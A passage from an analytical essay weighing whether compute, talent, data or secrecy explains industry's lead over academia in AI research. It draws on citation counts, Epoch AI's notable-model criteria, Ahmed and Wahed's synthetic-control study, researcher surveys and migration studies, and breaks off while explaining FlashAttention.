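Liang and colleagues compared how likely industry and academic papers were to become highly cited, using AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. They counted a paper as highly cited if it ranked in the top 10 percent for its year by citations over the following five years. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were about 74 percent more likely to be highly cited than those by academic-only teams. Industry teams still had an advantage over academic teams whose members had similar h-indexes, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher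 has written. This weakens the objection that industry leads only because it hires established stars, although an h-index is a poor guide to the ability of a gifted new PhD.

Liang and colleagues also found that academics led on a rough measure of novelty, based on how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of industry teams. Working with academics did not make industry's papers more novel by this measure, although working with companies did increase citations to academics' papers. An unusual list of references can reflect an odd topic as easily as an original idea, so the result is stronger evidence that the two groups do different kinds of work than that their work differs in quality.

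The number of most-cited papers from industry fell from 19 to 6 in two years, while companies gained compute faster than ever. This is hard to explain if more compute simply brings more influential research. Secrecy is the most likely explanation. Stanford HAI notes that many industrial labs now publish less often or disclose less when they do. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the number of parameters for several of their largest models.

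Conference papers show a milder version of the same trend. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues found that the share of papers acknowledging industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then slipped to 9 percent in 2022. They suggest that companies may be moving to their own publication channels. The 38 percent that Ahmed and his co-authors reported for industry's share of conference papers is from 2020, close to the peak. It fairly described the trend until then, but industry's share of papers did not keep rising afterward as its share of models did.

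Nobody can count the research that companies have kept to themselves, but we can roughly estimate its effect on the 2023 ranking. If secrecy explains the entire drop from 19 papers to 7, companies would otherwise have had 12 more papers in the top 100. Even if all 12 had replaced papers by academic-only teams, academia would have kept 30 places to industry's 19. Secrecy probably hides a good deal of industry's work, but academia's lead in this ranking does not depend on it.

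Citations have the opposite bias when companies do publish. The most-cited publications of 2023 include OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Meta's on Llama 2. Researchers who use a model usually cite the report that introduced it, whether or not they learned anything from its methods. Some of industry's citations therefore reflect use of its models.

### Compute in the definition of a notable model

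The counts of notable models have a more serious problem, because Epoch AI's cost criterion lets a model qualify on its training cost alone. At about $1.50 per H100-hour, the $1 million minimum pays for some 670,000 hours, or almost four months on all 248 GPUs in Stanford's Marlowe cluster. The 1 percent rule also raises the minimum as companies spend more. Once one model has cost $500 million to train, another has to cost at least $5 million to qualify this way.

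Several of Epoch AI's other rules and practices also favour companies. A model can qualify for its list by having a million monthly users, which few universities can reach. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers to list the one that used the most compute. Its staff follow the news and the announcements of leading labs, and add most of the less prominent models later, when they review the literature.

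The citation rule may have become stricter as well. Epoch AI's older guide required more than 1,000 citations, while its current documentation requires more than 5,000. Epoch AI still gives the lower figure on its main data page, and its *Changelog* does not record when the threshold changed or when the cost criterion was added. Readers therefore can't tell how much rule changes contributed to the fall in academia's count after 2023.

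Even quite large models often fail to qualify as notable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies at least 324 models that probably took more than 10²³ operations to train, of which only 156 counted as notable. The database leaves out models that companies never make public, so it misses some of industry's work too.

The number of notable models is somewhat arbitrary. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 with their own training run, excluding those made by further training an existing model. The AI Index listed 105 for the same year. About a third of these therefore seem to have been versions of other models, and a company that releases many versions of one model can get several entries from a single large training run.

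### The defenders' reply

Industry was well ahead before the cost criterion existed, so defenders of the compute view can argue that the criterion did not create the lead. Epoch AI's older guide, last edited in February 2024, lists four ways to qualify: a benchmark record, citations, historical importance and wide use. Stanford HAI's count of 51 to 15 was published two months later, so it probably reflects those rules. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped the wide-use and deployment criteria and still found that industry-only teams built most of the compute-intensive models.

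The recent gap is also too large for the criteria to explain easily. Even if four out of five of industry's 87 models in 2025 qualified only because they were expensive or popular, removing them would leave industry with about 17, more than twice as many as universities, joint teams and everyone else combined. Academic models missing from the earlier count would not have closed the gap in 2024 either. Epoch AI's total for that year grew by 37 between the two editions of the AI Index, and if all of those additions had come from universities, industry would still have led by 55 to 37.

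Defenders can accept that compute helps a model set a record, since that is the effect they are trying to explain. A better translation system is useful however its developers achieved it, so if they did it with more GPUs, compute produced something of value. This is a good answer for benchmark records but not for training cost, because spending $1 million on a model doesn't guarantee that the model is good.

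The harder problem for the compute view is that companies gained researchers and data along with their hardware. The case for it would be stronger if groups outside industry also built large models once they had the compute, and a few have. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry. They point to government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which offer exceptional funding and compute. In self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the largest model they found from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but used less than 1 percent of the compute behind industry's largest model.

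These cases suggest that a shortage of compute kept some capable groups from building large models, but they are too few to show how much compute mattered compared with other factors. The Beijing academy's funding could also pay for engineers, and the scientists behind ProtT5-XXL may have obtained time at Oak Ridge because they already had a strong project.

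## How deep learning divided the universities

Universities also differ in compute, so another way to test the compute view is to compare only universities. If compute matters, a sudden rise in its value should help well-equipped universities more than poorly equipped ones. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied such a rise, which followed the unexpected success of deep learning in 2012. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers of simple calculations.

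### The shock of 2012

The ImageNet contest tested how well models could recognise objects in images. AlexNet, a deep learning model, won in 2012 with results that surprised most of the field. Its developers had trained it on GPUs, which people had until then bought mainly for video games and computer graphics. In 2009, researchers had described deep learning as "too slow for large-scale applications". Before 2012, most AI researchers used similar general-purpose processors and competed mainly on their algorithms. Afterwards, groups with GPUs could try ideas that other groups could not.

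Ahmed and Wahed's method only works if deep learning took universities by surprise. Otherwise, the best-run universities might have bought GPUs and hired specialists in advance, and their later success would partly reflect good management. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite papers from as early as 2006 that discussed suitable hardware for neural networks, so a few labs probably had a head start.

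Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, and the other 47 covered areas such as databases, security and software engineering. They grouped universities by their place in the 2018 QS World University Rankings, and defined large technology firms as the 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500. They counted a paper for a group if at least one author worked at an institution in that group, so a paper by Google and a top-50 university counted once for each group.

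### How a synthetic control works

A synthetic control combines other conferences to match an AI conference before 2012. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead count changes that affected all of computer science as effects of deep learning. Subtracting the average change at other conferences would solve this only if AI conferences would otherwise have followed the same trend, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm.

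The hypothetical figures below are yearly numbers of papers from large firms.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI conference | 20 | 24 | 60 |
| Security conference | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Database conference | 30 | 34 | 38 |
| Half of each non-AI conference | 20 | 24 | 28 |

The average of the two non-AI conferences matches the AI conference exactly in 2010 and 2011, although neither resembles it alone. The researcher keeps the same weights for later years and predicts that the AI conference would have had 28 papers in 2015 without the shock. It actually had 60, so the estimated effect is 32 papers.

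Ahmed and Wahed used a generalised version of this method, which models the number of papers from a group at conference *i* in year *t*:

papers = αᵢ + ηₜ + β × (conference size) + λᵢfₜ + (effect of the shock) + error

Here αᵢ is the conference's usual level, ηₜ is a change common to all conferences that year, fₜ represents hidden trends, such as a rise in corporate research, and λᵢ is how strongly each conference follows those trends. The method estimates fₜ from the 47 non-AI conferences and each AI conference's λᵢ from the years before 2012. It then predicts each AI conference's count in later years and subtracts the prediction from the actual count.

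As a check, Ahmed and Wahed pretended that the shock had hit two software engineering conferences, and found no effect on large technology firms' papers there. They also pretended that it had come in 2009, and again found no significant effect. Both published checks are about firms, so they give less support to the estimates for universities.

The method also assumes that the shock did not affect non-AI conferences, which is doubtful. Researchers who moved into AI probably sent fewer papers elsewhere, which would lower the prediction and exaggerate their gains. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this problem for firms. The comparison group also includes robotics conferences, and because deep learning changed robotics too, including them would make the gains look too small.

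### Which groups gained and lost

The table gives the estimated change in papers per AI conference per year. In the second column of figures, Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers. In the third, they used the US News ranking instead of QS. A dagger marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Group | Main estimate | Divided credit | US News ranking |
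|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 | – |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +19.0 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2† | −6.1 | +6.4 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1† | −6.2 | −7.1† |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −14.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −4.2† |

The gain for large technology firms was small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Ahmed and Wahed point out that this timing matches the spread of GPUs, since few researchers trained models on them before 2014 and very large set-ups became practical only from about 2016. Large companies outside technology had no discernible gain.

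Elite universities gained under each ranking and method of counting, but the size of the gain depends heavily on both. The loss for universities ranked 201 to 300 is more stable, at 12 to 15 papers. (One passage in the study puts the main estimate at 8, but the results table and the introduction give 14.) These losses are small for any one university, since 14 papers across 100 universities is about one fewer paper per conference for every seven universities.

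Ahmed and Wahed describe the lower-ranked universities as "crowded out", but their estimates imply that these universities lost part of their expected share of a quickly growing field, not that they published fewer AI papers than before. Their model adjusts its predictions for conference size, so a conference that grows by 500 papers should gain about 63 from universities ranked 201 to 300. A shortfall of 14 would still leave it with 49 more papers from these universities than before. Adjusting for size has a drawback, because deep learning was one of the reasons AI conferences grew.

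Historically Black colleges and universities in the United States had no discernible gain or loss in papers, perhaps because they published so few. Together they published 260 papers at the AI conferences in 20 years, while Microsoft alone published 3,302.

### Why compare universities with one another

Companies differ from universities in pay, topics and secrecy as well as in compute. Universities ranked 20th and 250th both reward publication, rely on doctoral students and submit to the same conferences, so corporate goals and secrecy are unlikely to be the direct cause of any gap that opens between them.

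Elite universities had more money and better-known professors long before 2012, but the comparison over time controls for any advantage that stayed constant. An advantage can explain the new gap only if it grew or became more valuable after the shock.

Success in AI could also have raised a university's rank, which would exaggerate the top group's gains. Ahmed and Wahed therefore repeated the analysis with the 2011 QS ranking. The top 50 still gained 37 papers per conference per year, and universities ranked 201 to 300 still lost 14.

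### Other explanations for the split

Deep learning needed compute, large datasets and people who knew how to make it work, so all three became more valuable in 2012. Companies with the data and the expertise were looking for academic partners. Elite universities were better placed to benefit from all of these changes.

Company ties have the clearest effect in Ahmed and Wahed's figures. After the shock, joint papers between companies and top-50 universities rose by about 26 per conference per year, while those between companies and universities ranked 301 to 500 rose by 4. The overall gap that opened between the two groups was about 46 papers, so joint papers with companies could account for 22 of them, or nearly half. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate models.

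A company tie can be a source of compute. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that many AI professors spend part of their time in industry, where they can use large amounts of compute, unusual datasets and private models. The joint papers could therefore result from any of these, or from the work of the company's staff.

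Access to specialists is another plausible explanation. Ahmed and Wahed argue that researchers had a limited understanding of why deep learning worked, so newcomers had to learn it through formal training or years of practice. A department without specialists would have gained little from having many GPUs. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that deep learning researchers were more likely than others to move to companies, particularly from elite institutions. This suggests that elite universities had many of the researchers companies wanted, though they also lost some of them.

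Access to data probably explains less of the gap between universities than of the gap between universities and companies. Academics everywhere could use public datasets such as ImageNet, but usually needed a company partner to use private ones.

As further evidence that compute mattered, Ahmed and Wahed compared publication counts with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used to train the best-known models. After 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with 29 more papers per conference from companies, 4 more from top-50 universities and about 4 fewer from universities ranked 201 to 300. But the measure has only one value per year for the whole field, and salaries and company investment were rising in the same years, so the comparison can't separate their effects from that of compute.

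Ahmed and Wahed take the small figure for elite universities as a sign that these universities had limited compute compared with firms, and they write elsewhere that elite and mid-tier universities both lacked compute. If so, something other than compute must explain much of the elite universities' gain of 40 papers.

The study also examined abstracts of papers at AAAI, a large AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. Large firms and top-50 universities mentioned GPUs more often than universities ranked 301 to 500 did. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about the cost of computation. Their attention to cost is the study's most direct sign of a compute shortage, because researchers with enough hardware have less reason to worry about cost. The preference for older methods is more ambiguous, since people also tend to keep using the methods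 they trained in.

### Evidence that would separate compute from the rest

Ahmed and Wahed had no records of the hardware at each university, so they used university rank as a proxy for compute. The two are somewhat related in the United States. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that researchers at R1 universities, the country's most research-intensive group, used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national academic systems from 2014 to 2023. But they also made up about 71 percent of the users, so on average each used only about 1.2 times as much as a user elsewhere. Most of the difference in total use came from the number of users. The National Science Foundation workshop reported that many AI researchers did not know about these systems or were unwilling to learn to use them; extra hardware alone would not have helped those researchers much.

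Better evidence would come from comparing universities of similar rank, staff and company ties that opened GPU clusters in different years. If output rose soon after each cluster opened, before the university hired new specialists, compute would be the most likely cause. US universities got their first computers at different times from 1950 onwards, which allows a cleaner test of the same idea.

Researchers could also compare topics within deep learning. Theoretical work needs specialists but few GPUs, while training large image models needs both. A shortage of compute should therefore have hurt lower-ranked universities mainly in training large models, while a shortage of specialists should have hurt them in theory too. Besiroglu and colleagues' comparison of subfields uses similar logic but covers academia as a whole.

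### The period of large language models

Studies of the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 mostly describe who publishes and do not estimate what would have happened otherwise. Liang and Yu write in *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP* that resources for research on large language models are concentrated in companies and a few top universities. This is the pattern one would expect from Ahmed and Wahed's argument, but it does not show which resource matters most.

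A new synthetic control would be harder to build, because language models have spread through the rest of computer science. ICSE, one of the software engineering conferences that Ahmed and Wahed used as a check, now has a large body of research on them. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) covers all 1,918 papers in two ICSE tracks from 2019 to 2026. Only half of the US institutions active in those tracks since 2023 took part in research based on language models, and seven institutions appeared in more than half of those US papers. In Singapore, 11 of 15 active institutions took part.

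These figures show concentration, but they are weak evidence about compute. An institution with only one or two ICSE papers had few chances to publish on language models. Many of the papers, including 77 percent of those in the industrial practice track, used commercial models and so may not have needed a cluster.

Academia as a whole has kept pace with industry in the number of papers it posts online. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified AI preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. Papers by academic-only teams rose from 5,241 in 2021 to 18,335 in 2025, and papers by industry-only teams rose from 729 to 2,594. Both grew about 3.5-fold, although more than a third of the 2025 papers could not be classified. Academic and company researchers continued to write fewer papers together than they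 would have if they had teamed up at random. Maganur and Kejriwal did not separate universities by rank, so lower-ranked ones could have fallen behind even as the academic total grew.

Anyone repeating Ahmed and Wahed's study would also have to account for the growth of Chinese research. In 2026, the four largest contributors to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, were all Chinese universities, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Mainland China accounted for about 44 percent of the total among the 50 largest contributors. If lower-ranked universities elsewhere have lost part of their share to Chinese universities, researchers comparing universities by world rank could mistake that loss for the effect of a compute shortage.

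## The view that talent and data matter more than compute

Elite universities and large companies have better access to compute, skilled people and data. On one view, people and data are the scarcer inputs, and compute gets too much credit because it is easier to count. If so, more GPUs would do little for a typical group unless it could also hire people who know how to use them and get data worth training on. The most direct evidence is a survey of AI researchers. Studies of people who moved from universities to companies are also relevant, because they show the extent to which the strongest researchers have gathered where the compute is.

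### What researchers say limits their work

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022. They listed about 27,000 authors who had published in leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and used LinkedIn to add about 3,900 people with AI jobs in industry. Of the 533 responses, 410 were complete. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

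Respondents chose the project from the past five years that they thought had contributed most to their field, then rated how much each input had mattered to its success. They also said what they would spend money on first if a project's budget doubled, and what they thought had driven progress in AI as a whole.

| | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
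| First priority if the budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

The wording probably widened the gap in the first row. Respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" against "large amounts of compute". Almost every good project needs skill, but many need only a little compute.

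The budget question is more useful because respondents said what they would do with extra money, which is closer to the marginal return. But their answers depend on which resources they have to pay for themselves. Among academics, 82 percent used on-premises hardware, which their institution had often already bought. A researcher with free GPU time and no money for an assistant would sensibly spend extra money on the assistant first.

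Respondents attributed their own best work to people, but the field's progress to compute. Both can be right if a few very large projects account for much of that progress, because compute can then drive it even though most researchers seldom run short of compute. The survey gives every researcher equal weight, so it describes typical projects better than the most influential ones.

Gelles and colleagues also asked how often shortages had changed respondents' plans over the previous two years. Respondents rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute. Compute mattered more when they revised projects already under way. Some 76 percent had done so at least sometimes for lack of compute, about as often as for lack of researchers but less often than for lack of data.

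A shortage of compute therefore seems to shrink projects more often than it stops them. Shrinking a project can still lower the quality of the work. One respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more.

### Academics, industry researchers and heavy users

Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics had spent less on compute for their most compute-intensive project, but Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the number of GPU-hours. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions.

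Equal GPU-hours can represent very different amounts of compute, since an A100 is much faster than a desktop RTX 3090. The industry group was also broad, with engineers from start-ups and large companies of all kinds, so its results are weak evidence about the few labs with hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Heavy users of compute were the exception to the general pattern. The more GPU-hours people had used on their largest project, the more they worried about having enough compute in future, and academics with the highest usage worried most. The top group had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours on one project, which would occupy four GPUs for about 17 months. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans for lack of compute, and to call this shortage an important reason for leaving academia.

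Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive methods choose projects that need them, and then notice that they lack compute. They warn that a programme offering compute to everyone could widen the gap within academia, because heavy users would be the most eager to apply. A funder who wants the most research per GPU might accept this, since heavy users are the most likely to have work ready to run.

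### Objections to the survey

The answers are old for this field. Gelles and colleagues collected them a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the projects dated from as early as 2017. Musser, a co-author, wrote in an op-ed that policy should respond to the whole field and not just to a few "important but anomalous" language models. That was reasonable when most researchers worked on other things. Language models have since spread through much of computer science, so a new survey would probably find more people who want a lot of compute. It would also find many who study these models through an API or download open-weight ones, and may need few GPUs of their own.

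Another objection is that people may not miss projects they never considered. A student with four GPUs does not plan to train a model with 100 billion parameters, so that project never appears among the rejected ones. Gelles and Kinoshita accept much of this in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They think academics with little compute have already adapted by settling in subfields that need less. They add that more compute might still help the next set of researchers, or let people solve problems they can't solve now.

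However, the same objection applies to people and data. A professor with two students doesn't plan a project that needs thirty people, and few academics propose projects that need Google's search records. The projects researchers never considered would change the ranking only if many more of them needed compute than needed staff or private data. The survey can't show whether this is true, but the large models that only companies have built suggest that many unconsidered projects do need compute.

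The researchers surveyed may also overrate the importance of people like themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University group that ran the survey, warned of this kind of self-interest when it published the results, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Fewer than 2 percent of the people on the contact list replied, and those who did may differ from the rest.

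The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers in 2022 did not regard compute as their main problem, but much weaker evidence about how much more they would have produced with ten times the compute.

### The movement of researchers into industry

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry had risen to almost 70 percent. More recently, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched 150,000 people who had written computer science papers to their online job profiles. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 39 percent worked in industry three years later, compared with 53 percent of 2020 graduates, the latest group. The 2020 share is lower than 70 percent partly because the study covers all of computer science and many countries.

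The share of these PhDs at the six largest technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5 to 11 percent. The share in tenure-track jobs, the usual path to a permanent professorship, fell from 26 to 15 percent. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments.

Established researchers have moved to industry too. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. They found that the share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. About 70 percent of those who left a university were still in industry five years later.

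Companies have hired selectively. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that highly cited researchers and those who worked on deep learning were the most likely to leave academia. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, before moving, researchers who joined the six top firms had published almost twice as much in core areas of AI as those who took tenure-track jobs. Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, for example, built AlexNet at the University of Toronto, and all three joined Google in 2013. Their later papers at Google count as the output of a compute-rich group, but they had proved their ability before they had Google's compute.

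Hiring can greatly distort a comparison between groups. Suppose that 100 researchers in a department write 100 strong papers a year. The best ten write four each, and the other 90 write 60 between them. A company with a large cluster then hires the best ten, who continue to write four each. The company produces 4 strong papers per researcher a year and the department about 0.67, a sixfold gap, even though compute has had no effect on anyone's work.

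Miserocchi and colleagues also tested whether success makes researchers more likely to move to these firms. They used ICLR, which publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. For papers with middling scores, acceptance depended partly on luck. They compared first-time authors whose papers ICLR accepted with authors whose papers it rejected, giving more weight to rejected authors with similar scores, careers and publication records. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. For students and postdocs, the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year.

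This is unusually direct evidence that part of the link between success and compute runs from success to compute, because a successful paper helped its author get a job at a company with a great deal of compute. The comparison is less clean than a lottery, since accepted papers still had slightly higher average scores after the weighting. The lasting effect also appeared mainly among men. Women with accepted papers were more likely to get tenure-track jobs instead, so the strongest young researchers did not all end up at companies with the most compute.

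### What researchers publish after they move

Researchers who move to companies publish much less afterwards, although they should produce more if compute greatly increased research output. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left academia with others who moved between universities. Three years later, those who had left were publishing about 64 percent fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group, but their patents had increased more than sixfold. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, five years after the move, people at the six top firms published 46 percent fewer AI papers and 65 percent fewer papers in other areas, relative to those who had taken tenure-track jobs.

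Companies reward products and patents and keep some of their research secret, so these falls don't mean that compute makes people less productive. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the moves remove about 1,050 AI papers a year from the public record, though this estimate would be too high if researchers had published unusually fast to get hired.

The pattern is different for highly cited papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the top firms became relatively more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations, and less likely to write one in other areas of computer science. Better hardware could explain this, but so could companies releasing mainly their strongest work, or the attention that a well-known company's models attract.

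Jurowetzki and colleagues followed citations for longer and found that researchers' citation rank rose soon after they joined a company, then fell back over about ten years. In a later study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), they found that work after the move tended to be less novel and have less impact. Compute alone does not easily explain a temporary rise, because most researchers who move stay in industry and keep their access to it. Some of the early rise may come from papers they had begun at the university. The later decline may be because of secrecy, or because companies tend to hire people at a high point in their careers.

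### What students lose when professors leave

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) helps separate the effect of talent from that of compute. Gofman and Jin identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found start-ups. They then counted how many students from the affected universities went on to found AI start-ups. A university normally keeps its computers when a professor leaves, so any loss to students is more likely to come from the missing expertise.

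A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer AI founders among those students. Their start-ups raised about 20 percent, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin attribute the difference to teaching, because students who had already enrolled could learn something from a professor before the departure and later students could not. The effect was stronger for departures of deep learning professors, at top-ranked departments and among students with a master's or PhD.

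Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. The best PhD applicants did not seem to avoid the affected universities, judging by how many winners of prestigious AI fellowships enrolled. A local economic slump is unlikely to be the cause, because 87 percent of the AI founders set up their companies in another city. If the universities as a whole had been in decline, their graduates would probably also have founded fewer start-ups in other areas of information technology, but they did not.

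This is good evidence that expertise is hard to replace, even with free courses and public code. But founding a company is a different outcome from doing research. Professors may also take grants and company contacts with them, some of which pay for compute. The results therefore support the view that talent matters, but they don't measure whether it matters more than GPUs.

### Compute as a reason to move

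Migration makes compute look more productive than it is, because the most capable people end up where the GPUs are. But compute also helps attract them. Suppose the ten researchers in the hypothetical example joined the company for its cluster. The GPUs then brought the company 40 papers a year without improving anyone's work, and the field gained nothing because the department lost the same 40.

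Whether to adjust for talent therefore depends on who is asking. A public funder wants to know how much more the same people would produce with extra compute, so it should compare researchers of equal ability. A company deciding whether to buy another cluster should also count the people the cluster will attract. Comparing researchers of equal ability would leave out that benefit and understate the value of compute to the company.

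Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025 is the clearest example of compute helping to attract talent. Mark Zuckerberg told The Information that Meta offered researchers more compute than its rivals did, which helped both with the research itself and with "attracting the best people" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In a later interview with Sources, *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he said Meta was "way higher on compute per researcher than any other lab".

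Zuckerberg was recruiting when he made his claim, which is a reason for some caution about it. A lab can also raise its compute per researcher by employing fewer people. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab had about 57 percent as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If both used the same share of their compute for research, Meta's lab would have had more per researcher than OpenAI only if it employed fewer than about 57 percent as many researchers.

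Pay was another attraction besides compute. Palazzolo, in *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals*, mentions pay packages of $100 million. Akcigit and colleagues found that the earnings needed to be in the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry had already risen from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, adjusted for inflation, while the figure in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. In CSET's 2022 survey, most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry. Heavy users of compute were more likely to name it, and they are probably more like the people Meta wanted.

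Large amounts of compute also make talented people worth more to a company. In The Information's *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook*, Zuckerberg argued that Meta's spending on compute made it worth competing hard for 50 to 70 top researchers. If Meta paid 70 people $100 million each, it would spend $7 billion, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions it planned to spend on data centres. A researcher who made those data centres even 5 percent more useful would easily justify that pay. On this reasoning, companies with the most compute will usually pay the most for talent, so talent and compute will become harder to separate as clusters grow.

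Meta's earlier record gives some support to the view that talent matters more than compute. SemiAnalysis (2025), a firm that studies the chip industry, called the company's large Llama 4 Behemoth model an "epic fail", although Meta was already one of the largest buyers of GPUs. But SemiAnalysis also said Meta had been "GPU-poor" per researcher before its new spending. The failure could therefore have come from a lack of the right people, too little compute per researcher, or poor decisions about the model.

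### Private data

Companies collect large amounts of data by running their products, as Eastwood points out in *Study*, an article on the research by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. People search, click, upload photographs and correct translations, and companies can use many of these records for training. Universities have no equivalent source. Since Google and Meta have vast numbers of both users and GPUs, anyone comparing their labs with universities can credit compute for results that came partly from data.

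The usual way of estimating training compute adds to the confusion, because the total rises with the amount of text as well as with the size of the model. Consider two models with a billion parameters each, one trained on 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) and the other on 200 billion:

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

The second model took ten times the compute only because its developer had ten times the text. If it performs better, researchers who relate performance only to compute will attribute the whole improvement to compute. A group with only the smaller dataset could use as much compute by training on it ten times, but repeated text usually improves a model less than new text does. Extra compute therefore helps a group less once it has run out of new text.

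Researchers' job changes are consistent with the idea that data and compute jointly attract talent. Akcigit and colleagues found that the yearly share of AI academics under 40 who left for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent after 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer. The share who left for other companies stayed at about 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues argue that the large companies were best placed to use the transformer because they had private datasets and expensive infrastructure. These companies also had more money for salaries, so the pattern can't show whether data, infrastructure or pay mattered most.

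A group that owns data still needs people to make it usable. Most of the respondents who discussed data in the survey by Gelles and colleagues wanted datasets that someone had cleaned, organised and maintained. Even Meta, with its billions of users, paid for outside help, buying 49 percent of the data company Scale AI in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. This work takes skilled people, so part of the apparent advantage in data comes from having the staff to prepare it.

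Private data can't explain every success, since AlexNet's developers trained it on ImageNet, which anyone could use. Public datasets allow a fairer test of how much compute matters, because every group starts with the same examples. This comparison is harder to make for recent commercial models, whose developers often disclose neither the data nor the amount of compute.

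## The view that scarce compute encourages better methods

A third view of the return to compute is that compute-poor groups contribute more than their hardware suggests. Researchers who can't afford more compute can look for ways to need less of it, and the largest companies then adopt the methods they find. A shortage plausibly leads researchers to work on efficiency, but it is harder to show that it makes them better at improving it, or that groups with plenty of compute would have missed the same ideas.

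Three methods from academic and independent researchers are the usual examples. FlashAttention speeds up a central calculation in language models, QLoRA cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning, and Muon cuts the compute needed for pre-training.

### FlashAttention

Transformers rely on attention, a calculation that compares every token in a text with every other token. Doubling the length of the text therefore quadruples the comparisons. Many researchers had tried to approximate attention with fewer operations, but their methods often ran no faster in practice. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) argued that these researchers had overlooked the time GPUs spend moving data.

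An A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory and 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory for each of its 108 processors. The on-chip memory is about ten times as fast. Standard software wrote the whole table of comparisons to main memory and then read it back. FlashAttention divides the table into blocks that fit in the on-chip memory and finishes the work on each block there.

The obstacle is that attention converts each row of scores into weights that add up to one. To do this, the GPU raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which seems to require the whole row at once. FlashAttention instead keeps a running total. It also subtracts the highest score so far from every score, so that the exponentials don't become too large to store. When a new block arrives, the total becomes:

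new total = e^(old maximum − new maximum) × old total + e^(block maximum − new maximum) × block total

Both terms put earlier results on the same scale, so the final weights are exact apart from rounding. FlashAttention also saves memory traffic when training needs the table again to work out how to adjust the parameters, because it recalculates the table instead of storing it.

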